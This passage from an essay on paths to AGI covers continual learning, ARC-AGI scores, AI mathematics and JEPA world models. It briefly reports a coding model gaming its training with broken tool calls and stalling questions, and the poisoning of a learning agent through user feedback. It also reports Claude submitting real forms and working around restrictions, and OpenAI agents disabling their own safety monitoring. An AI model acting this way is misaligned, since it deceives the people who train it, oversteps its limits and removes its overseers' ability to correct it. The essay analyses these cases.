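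Bad data is harder to deal with. A model that learns from its users will learn from malicious ones too, and someone could teach a purchasing agent over several weeks that invoices from a certain supplier need no checking. An auditor could find and delete that instruction in a file of notes, but not easily in the weights, where it would be a slight change to millions of numbers. Honest feedback can also do damage. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make deliberately broken tool requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training software discarded those examples instead of penalising them. Later it began asking users questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The company noticed both problems and changed the rewards, but a small firm whose agent learns from its own staff may have nobody who would notice such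 problems.

Safety testing also assumes that the weights stay fixed. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains, when a government institute tests a model for dangerous abilities, it tests the version that the developer will release, and the result holds until the next version. If the weights change every night, the result may be out of date by morning. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes this as a bigger problem than computing time, because every benchmark report, security review and outside approval applies to one particular set of weights. It proposes a way for a model to learn while the released file stays the same. That would help with record-keeping, but a model that behaves differently needs new tests even if its file is unchanged.

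Automatic tests can run on every update, as Cursor's do, but people need much longer to search thoroughly for dangerous behaviour. A developer could compromise by letting agents record their experience in notes and training the model on it once a month, with a full review each time. An agent would then have to work its first month in a new job without any update to its weights.

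## Coping with the unfamiliar: sample efficiency and generalisation

During its first month in a job, an agent with fixed weights has to rely on what it learned in training and what it can work out from a few examples. Critics of LLMs expect it to struggle because, they say, LLMs need far more examples than people to learn a skill (low sample efficiency), and what they learn carries over poorly to cases unlike those examples (weak generalisation). Neither weakness shows when the training data contain many similar cases. A model that has read a million tax returns will probably do well on the next one, even if it would do badly under a tax code that had just come into force.

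### Skill and intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that skill alone proves little, because a developer with unlimited data can produce a highly skilled system that can't handle anything new. Intelligence, for him, is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula is roughly

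$$\text{intelligence}\;\sim\;\underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\;\;\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system knew about a task at the start, and experience is the information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that information. If two people start chess with the same knowledge and reach the same strength, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the faster learner is more intelligent in this sense. The full formula expresses all these terms as amounts of information that no program can calculate exactly, so researchers can use it to guide the design of tests but not to score a model.

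Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks LLMs do badly by this kind of standard. In late 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a coding model that fixes a bug by introducing another, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He explained how such a model can still win programming contests by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the 100-hour student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are more like the 10,000-hour student, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that companies pick training tasks that resemble the public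 benchmarks, which would make models score better than their everyday usefulness would suggest.

This is an anecdote and an analogy from someone whose company has raised $3 billion to look for a better way of learning. The coding models he described are also more than a year old.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words (about 130 million tokens) by about the age of 13. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant 72B, a model that would have been fairly standard in 2023 or 2024 and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, over 8,000 times as many as the child hears. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, was trained on about 36 trillion, about 280,000 times as many.

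The comparison is unfair in several ways. Qwen3 was trained on text in over a hundred languages and on a good deal of law, medicine and programming, which no 13-year-old knows. Sutskever grants that a teenager knows much less than a model, but says teenagers know it more deeply and don't make the mistakes models make. Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, though children born blind learn to talk without visual data.

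A child's brain is also the product of evolution, whereas an LLM starts from random weights, so pretraining has to do some of evolution's work as well as the work of childhood. Sutskever agrees that evolution prepared people for sight and movement, and thinks this helps explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so if people learn those quickly too, they must have a better way of learning than LLMs have. That doesn't quite follow, since mathematics may draw on much older abilities such as planning and a sense of space. Still, evolution can't have passed down anything like a trained model, because the human genome is too small. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 MB, while a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 GB.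 The genome has room for a good learning method and some useful biases, but not for much knowledge.

A fairer comparison treats pretraining as the model's upbringing and counts how many examples an adult and a trained model each need to learn the same new task. LLMs do much better by this measure, because they can learn an invented word or an unfamiliar file format from two or three examples in the context window, with no change to their weights. LLM researchers and Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, disagree mainly about how far this kind of learning can go.

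### Byrnes's case for a brain-like design

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack and nobody has found yet. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a roughly uniform sheet of 100 million repeating units that starts out random and learns. With this one design, unmodified, people invented farming, science and rockets. A person can learn to operate a new remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, without anyone having to run a research project first. Byrnes thinks AI companies make up for the missing core with huge amounts of computing and engineering. He guesses that a brain-like system could train to human level on something like a single gaming graphics card.

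This is the purest form of the replacement answer. The cortex shows that a more efficient way of learning exists, but not that anyone will find it by 2032. Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how the cortex works, that simulations based on current theories are toys, and that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away. When people objected that somebody would have found such a method by now, he replied that the Riemann hypothesis was also still unproved, despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, which doesn't refute his reply but does cast doubt on his prediction that LLMs will be no more important than earlier research tools in the search for a new method.

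In the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes proposes training an LLM on data with everything related to linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not solve tricky problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model has to build up all these concepts within its fixed number of layers each time it produces a token. A student would spend weeks on the books, and her brain would change during that time, so a page she couldn't understand in week one would be clear by week five.

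Written reasoning is the obvious way to get around a fixed number of layers. A commenter suggests that the model could work out what a matrix is, write down an explanation that suits it, and build on that later. Byrnes replies that the textbooks already contain explanations, and that the model's own notes only make the textbook longer. The commenter thinks reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes it can absorb quickly, and to try another explanation when one doesn't help, but agrees that current models would fail. Nobody has run the experiment, which would be expensive because linear algebra appears in so much scientific text.

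### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to give people and machines tasks that they haven't prepared for. In the first two versions, a puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. In a simple puzzle, each input might contain several shapes, and the output only the largest one, painted in the colour of the smallest. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the right output for a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the evaluation sets include only puzzles that at least two people had solved.

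ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting on a grid and watching what changes. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats as a measure of learning efficiency. Without that rule, a player could score well through persistent trial and error, without understanding the game. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a method that recorded every state it visited and systematically explored the rest. It easily beat the leading LLMs of the time on the preview games.

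| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (early o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | under 1% (all frontier models at launch) | 70.3% standard setup, 100% adapted setup (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

The figures for ARC-AGI-1 come from a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the latest scores, except for the 70.3%, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Each test challenged models for less time than the one before. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed near zero for about four years, while GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 within six months of the test's launch.

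### Practice puzzles and adapted setups

Some of this progress came from training for the tests. Chollet told Fast Company, in remarks reproduced in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, that developers were trying to guess every possible task in advance, which he called "preemptive brute forcing". *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that fixed sets of puzzles lose their value once training data target them. Under Chollet's formula, such training raises both the score and the experience, so the higher score is little evidence of greater intelligence.

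The public results suggest that practice on puzzles doesn't carry over very far. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%), but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Some of that difference may come from the harness, but several other cheap models show the same pattern.

The harness had a large effect on the leading models too. ARC Prize's standard setup gives every model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with an earlier version of this setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes two fixes, keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of cutting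 off old context. The same two changes raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, in the company's own harness.

An adapted setup can undermine a result if people have built their knowledge of the games into it. OpenAI's two settings contain no such knowledge, and OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and its coding agent. Human players, too, remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The adapted score is therefore the better guide to whether a complete system can learn an unfamiliar game, which is the relevant question under the working standard for AGI. The standard score measures whether a model can write notes good enough to replace its own lost reasoning, which also matters at work. GPT-6.2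 Astra scores 70.3%, so it often fails to do this. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a somewhat higher score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The action counts are the most impressive evidence. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and in the adapted setup GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the median person who finished that level. The model invented a compact shorthand for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan. It built up unfamiliar concepts over many turns with fixed weights, which is a small version of what Byrnes thinks LLMs can't do. But each game has only a handful of rules, far fewer than the dozens of interdependent concepts in linear algebra.

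### Chollet's current view

Headlines still present Chollet as the leading sceptic. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his 2024 remark that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years. But by the end of 2024 he was telling people to update their intuitions about AI because of o3. The best guide to his present position is ARC Prize's post on GPT-6 Astra, which he reviewed before it was published. In it, ARC Prize calls the model a "step-function change" and real progress towards generalisation, and admits that it had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It does not call Astra AGI because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals, whereas it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

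*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related criticism that this whole approach to testing may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. If models that have mastered ARC-AGI-3 start near zero again on the next version, most of what they gained was skill at that kind of game. If they do well on the day it launches, before anyone can train for the new format, it will be hard to keep saying that LLMs generalise badly.

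### Mathematical discoveries as evidence of originality

Open problems in mathematics test a different kind of unfamiliarity, because no solution exists in the training data. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

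One of the results OpenAI released that day was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation. Suppose a program has to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which almost nobody believes. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional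 case only in 2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November.

Scepticism about AI mathematics has quickly become outdated. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) judged in August that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", two months before the Unique Games proof. A criticism that has held up better is that the models recombine existing ideas. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan took this view of an earlier result, the disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that he called it a genuine conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions but still combined ideas from the literature. Most human mathematics would fit that description too. If Moshkovitz is right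 about the new construction, the Unique Games proof went further than the Erdős result.

But people had already chosen and stated all of these problems. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. They list examples by AI of the first two, but put a question mark under frameworks. They think AI lacks the skill of asking the right question. The mathematician Collas (2026) goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calling theorems the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its real product. That argument is about the purpose of mathematics, and it may not matter to an employer who needs a theorem.

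Mathematics also has proof checkers, which can filter out a model's mistakes with little effort. Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) points out that a theory in physics still needs an experiment, however well AI solves the equations. Experiments take months and cost money, so a model that is right about 9% of the time would be much less useful in physics than in mathematics.

### The Einstein test

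Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of the missing ability. A developer would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that could do this "would be AGI". In an older interview, excerpted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a system that plays Go at champion level could have invented the game.

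Several small teams have tried versions of the test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and then described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But Hla reports that it failed most of the time and seemed to be imitating the language of old physics books.

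These failures are weak evidence about frontier models, because there isn't enough old text to train one. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) names Talkie as one of the largest historical models, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of English from before 1930, less than 1% of the amount in Qwen3's training data. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911 doesn't work reliably either. Later knowledge also leaks into the old collections through wrong dates and modern prefaces, and one model with a 1930 cutoff could answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 dated events. A model that recalls events from after its cutoff was trained on later text, but a weak model that recalls hardly anything will pass the check even if its training data included later text.

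Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks LLMs would fail the test even with enough text. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) divides reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction invents a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling observation. Einstein had too little data for induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions, so he needed abduction. Zahavy concludes that LLMs could have proved the theorems of relativity but could not have come up with its assumptions. He wants to add world models to supply physical intuition.

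An experiment by Mullainathan and colleagues in July 2026 gives this some support. They trained a model on many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different wrong law for each system. However, it was a specialised model for predicting orbits, not a frontier LLM with tools. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra found hidden rules from sparse observations better than most people did. Those rules are much simpler than general relativity, but finding them is still abduction, so Zahavy's claim that LLMs are "structurally incapable" of it looks too strong.

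### An uneven profile

Models that do well on unfamiliar games and open conjectures still make mistakes in situations most office workers would handle. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists 20 visa form submissions through a US State Department site and a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. The same month OpenAI described two agents that had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

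A person practising on a form would normally notice that it belonged to a real police force. An agent trained on forms with no consequences may not notice, which would be a failure of generalisation. But the agents may also have noticed and carried on, since Anthropic found that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Sutskever had suggested that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded, and OpenAI guessed that its two agents had been too persistent. More capable models won't necessarily avoid this problem, because they also need persistence to finish long tasks.

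Uneven ability creates extra work even when it causes no dramatic failures. *The Wire* also cites an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review offset the gains. Reviewers can spot-check a colleague whose weak points they know, but they have to check nearly everything from a model that proves theorems and then misreads a simple instruction.

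Most of the proposed remedies keep the LLM. Sutskever favours value functions, which estimate during a task how well it is going. Training could then penalise pursuing a bad idea as soon as the estimate showed that it wasn't working, instead of waiting for a grade on the final result. He compares this to a chess player who knows at once that losing a piece was a mistake, and to a teenage driver who can feel how badly she is driving without an instructor's grade. But he says that anything a value function can do is possible without one, only more slowly, so value functions probably don't fully explain why people generalise better.

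Chollet has long wanted to combine neural networks, which recognise patterns well, with symbolic programs that a system writes for each new problem. The Decoder compares such a system to a skilled programmer inventing custom solutions. LLMs with a code tool have started to do this without a new core design. In one harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own maze solver for the game with the guards, then added combat rules and a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first prize for open-source ARC-AGI-3 entries to a small LLM that plays by writing and running Python.

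Another proposal is to move new concepts into the weights quickly. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, uses a second network to turn a document immediately into an adapter for the LLM, without the usual training run. If it worked for a whole textbook, it would get round Byrnes's objection, because the model would no longer have to rebuild every concept from the context each time it produced a token. Byrnes doubts that it amounts to real continual learning. His linear algebra experiment could settle the matter. Researchers would train a model without any linear algebra, turn the textbooks into an adapter, and test the model on problems that the books don't cover.

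## Modelling the physical world: prediction from video, and robots

People never write down most of what they know about the physical world, such as how far a full cup can tilt before it spills. Yann LeCun thinks this is one reason LLMs will not lead to AGI. He left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which raised a reported $1 billion in its seed round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Of the proposals to replace LLMs, his is the most fully worked out, because it includes both a different prediction target for the network and a different way to choose actions.

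### LeCun's case against learning from text

In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) write that LLMs have "no understanding of reality". Such models learn only from text, which is unlikely to describe all the experiments that people and animals carry out with their own bodies. Babies learn mostly by watching. Between two and six months, they grasp that hidden objects still exist and that solid things don't pass through each other, and at around ten months they begin to understand gravity.

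LeCun also often compares the data a child takes in through sight with the text used to train a language model. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He usually estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes per second, or about 115 terabytes over that time. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which at four bytes each is roughly 140 terabytes. The amounts are similar, so the argument has to rest on what the data contain. Video shows motion and contact directly, and a child can also reach out and test a guess.

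Parts of Dawid and LeCun's 2023 argument are out of date. They objected that LLMs lack visual input, but the leading models now accept images. They also objected that most networks take a fixed number of steps from input to output, but models can get around this by writing out their reasoning. Their claim that predicting every detail is a poor way to learn from video has held up better.

### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

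An LLM can give a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens that might come next, but nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video. The number of possible colour images of just 256 by 256 pixels has about 473,000 digits. A network that has to output a single prediction tends to produce the average of all the plausible futures, which is blurry. Most of the detail in a frame also doesn't matter, since a robot reaching for a cup doesn't need to predict the position of every leaf outside the window.

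LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compact encoding of the next frame. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a simple version, which LeCun helped to write. For a robot arm that has to move a cup, it works like this:

1. An encoder network turns the camera image $o_t$ into a vector $z_t$.
2. A predictor network takes $z_t$ and an action $a_t$, such as "move 5 cm left", and outputs a guess $\hat z_{t+1}$ at the encoding of the next image.
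3. The encoder then encodes the image that the camera really recorded next, and training adjusts both networks to bring the guess closer to that encoding.

The prediction loss is the squared distance between the two vectors:

$$L_{\text{pred}}=\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

The encoder can minimise this loss without learning anything useful, because it produces the target as well as the predictor's input. If it gives every image the same vector, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the encodings contain no information about the images. Researchers call this collapse. A milder problem is that shrinking all the encodings to a tenth of their size cuts the loss to a hundredth without any learning.

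Maes and colleagues prevent collapse with a second term:

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda R(Z)$$

Here $Z$ is a batch of encodings, $\lambda$ is a weight (0.1 by default), and $R$ measures how far the batch departs from a standard normal distribution, which forms a bell curve in every direction. The software projects the encodings onto 1,024 random directions and compares the distribution along each one with a bell curve. Identical encodings would form a spike in every direction and incur a large penalty. The encoder therefore has to give different images different encodings, and the prediction loss favours features that help predict the next state.

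To act, the system encodes a picture of the goal as $z_g$ and searches for actions that lead there. It starts with random action sequences, uses the predictor to imagine the result of each after $H$ steps, and scores them by

$$C=\lVert \hat z_H-z_g\rVert^2$$

It keeps the best action sequences, samples new ones similar to them and repeats the process. The robot performs only the first few actions, then takes a new picture and plans again, so that prediction errors don't build up.

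Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists six modules in LeCun's complete design, including a configurator that sets up the others for each task. The cost module contains hard-wired drives comparable to pain and hunger, plus a trainable part that predicts them. Researchers have developed the world model furthest.

### V-JEPA 2's robot trials

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* was the first large test of the idea on robots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a billion-weight encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and trained the network to predict the encodings of the hidden parts. To avoid collapse, they took the targets from a second encoder whose weights were a slow moving average of the first one's. Most of this video doesn't record actions in a usable form, so they then froze the encoder and trained a new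 predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, paired with data on its movements.

They tested the result on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. For comparison they used Octo, an open model that had learned from over a million recorded robot movements to imitate human operators. Each figure below covers 20 trials:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
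| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but with only 20 trials, a score of 65% is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 82%. The system also had a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied intermediate pictures of the gripper holding the object and of the object near its destination, and the software moved on to the next picture after a set number of steps. This may explain why the robot did better at the whole task with the box than at grasping the box alone. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. Triggs (2026), in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't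 a better chatbot?*, makes the fair point that JEPA still needs plenty of training data, since its promise lies in predicting something different.

Assran and colleagues also planned robot actions with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that draws the predicted frames. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. At 18 actions per task, planning takes over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task. This was apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and the team that built V-JEPA 2 ran it, so specialists in Cosmos might have done better.

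### What AMI Labs has shown since

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, has only 15 million weights and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained vision networks, and performed competitively on simulated tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place. Its prediction error also jumps when something physically impossible happens. That is a promising sign of physical understanding, but the tests used small simulated worlds, and recognising an impossible event in an ordinary home video is much harder.

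AMI Labs' most substantial result so far addresses planning over longer periods. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stack several JEPAs so that one step at each level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, its first predicted state becomes the target for the next level down, and the lowest level chooses the movements. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to cross a maze. Its legs swing too fast to predict many steps ahead, so the upper levels stopped representing the legs' position but still represented the ant's place in the maze. The system succeeded 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three.

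More levels did not always help. Adding a fourth level lowered the maze score to 63%, and using three levels gave poor results at pushing the T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to supply enough training examples.

On real video, the encoder collapsed in another way. It kept the background and dropped the robot, because in recordings from many different rooms the easiest thing to predict is that the room will stay the same. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the network to infer which action came between two successive encodings. With this change, H-JEPA's plans followed an expert's arm movements more closely than plans made with a single level. But the team only compared planned paths with recordings, and names control of a physical robot as a next step. In August 2026, Huxiu's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026) still described V-JEPA 2 as the most complete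 public demonstration of the approach.

LeCun and his collaborator Randall Balestriero went further in a study they posted on 29 October, claiming that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size (reported in Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026)). This supports the idea that the training data and objective matter as well as size. It would be stronger evidence of a route to AGI if the small model could also do some of the LLM's tasks. A manager at AMI Labs said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products (ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026)).

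### Systems that generate what they predict

Other companies do predict pixels. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a prompt such as "a snowy mountain at dusk" into a scene a user can walk around in for a few minutes and change, for instance by making it rain. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, makes three-dimensional scenes. Its *Atlas* (2026) presents the company's newest model, which generates up to a minute of video along a camera path the user chooses. The model can also rebuild a real place from photographs, so that robots can practise in a simulation of it. Atlas is a transformer that generates what comes next from a context of text, images, video and 3D data, so a system that models space can have a design close to an LLM's.

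DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from September 2025, comes closer to an agent that can plan than models that only generate convincing scenes. It learned to predict the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then practised inside its own predictions without playing the real game. It learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a landscape that is new each time, though it rarely succeeded. Danijar Hafner, who led the project, told Huxiu's source that the method could let robots fold clothes and stack dishes, and that only data, computing power and deployment at scale were missing.

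Hafner also questions whether a world model should discard as much detail as LeCun wants. His Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but makes its predictions in a compressed internal form, so his approach is closer to LeCun's than it sounds. Balestriero concedes that nobody yet knows how to tell whether the information a JEPA keeps is the useful part. In support of LeCun's view, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study of video models in which training to predict, rather than to reconstruct the input, made their internal vectors informative about actions.

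### Do language models already contain world models?

LeCun's argument would be much weaker if LLMs built a model of the world as a by-product of predicting text. To look for such a model, researchers record a network's internal vectors and train a second, very simple network, called a probe, to read off some fact that the text never states. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) collects the main results. In the clearest one, a small transformer was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and a probe could recover the whole board from its internal vectors with over 99% accuracy. Researchers have similarly found board positions in a chess model, and locations and dates in Meta's Llama 2.

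A probe can find information that the network never uses. But in the Othello work, researchers also altered the internal vectors to flip a piece on the network's internal board, and its predicted moves changed to fit the new position. This is strong evidence that the network was using the board.

However, a 2024 study found that a model can give valid taxi routes without learning an accurate map of the city. Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models gave valid routes almost every time, but when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the model's answers, and it contained impossible streets that ran over other streets.

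The choice of training data explains some of this failure. Models trained on random walks through the streets formed much better maps, presumably because their data showed what follows a wrong turn. An LLM trained by reinforcement learning also learns from the results of its own mistakes, which the taxi models never did. All of the taxi models were also small networks trained only on directions.

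Evidence on newer, general models is mixed. LLMs lost track of the position in the game that Alaswad and colleagues wrote, but GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 required at least a temporary model of each game. LLMs can evidently build world models, but it is still unclear how reliably they do so, especially for physical scenes, where people understand far more than they could describe.

### From text prediction to world models by degrees

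Dubois argues that LLMs are a special case of world models. A world model needs a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives the next state. For an LLM, the state is the text so far, the action is to choose a token, and the rule is to add that token to the text. This is correct, but it tells us little about how well LLMs model the physical world. The rule that gives the next state of a real falling glass contains the physics, whereas Dubois's rule only appends a token, so everything the model knows about glass goes into choosing that token.

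The more useful part of the argument is a series of steps from one design to the other, most of which researchers have already tried:

| What the network predicts | Training data | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | Internet text | The basis of today's LLMs |
| Several tokens at once | Internet text | 15% better on a coding test |
| A summary of the text to come | Internet text | Better mathematics and reasoning |
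| Its own next internal vector | Internet text | Better planning, up to 3.3 times faster |
| The encoding of the next observation, given an action | Recordings that include the actions | Planning for robots |

Only the last step stops using internet text. Dubois estimates that about a billion suitable recordings exist, compared with some ten trillion tokens of text, and calls this a data cliff. V-JEPA 2 suggests the shortage is less severe, since it learned mostly from ordinary video and then needed only 62 hours of robot data.

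Alaswad and colleagues take the opposite view. They accept that LLMs contain some knowledge of states and physical regularities, but say that the training objective doesn't force this knowledge to be consistent. Very different situations can produce the same sentence, so more text alone may never reveal which one is real. They also stress the difference between seeing and doing, which a model that only observes can't easily detect. Storms often follow a fall in a barometer's needle, but pushing the needle down by hand won't cause one.

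This argument is stronger against a model trained on raw measurements than against an LLM, because LLMs learn from text that includes detailed explanations of how barometers work. Reinforcement learning also lets an LLM act and see the consequences, at least on a computer. Alaswad and colleagues concede that a world model trained on passive video could also mistake correlation for cause. They propose combining the broad knowledge of language models with an explicit model of how states change, which is closer to the extension answer than you would expect from their criticism.

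Researchers have begun to build such combinations. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model with about 8 billion weights, and the combined model outperformed others of its size on several tests of answering questions about videos. But it scored only 44.5% on one of these tests, which asks the same question about two nearly identical clips and requires both answers to be right. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system, LCDrive, that alternates between proposing an action and predicting its effect before it commits to a path. JEPA robots could also use a language model to accept goals in words. They currently need a picture of the goal, which is hard to provide in advance for a task like "tidy the kitchen".

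### Robots that run on language models

The main alternative for robots is to keep the language model and train it to control a robot. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represented each part of a movement as one of 256 values and wrote these values as tokens, so that a model trained on web text and images could continue a prompt with an action. Human operators supplied the training examples by steering robots by hand.

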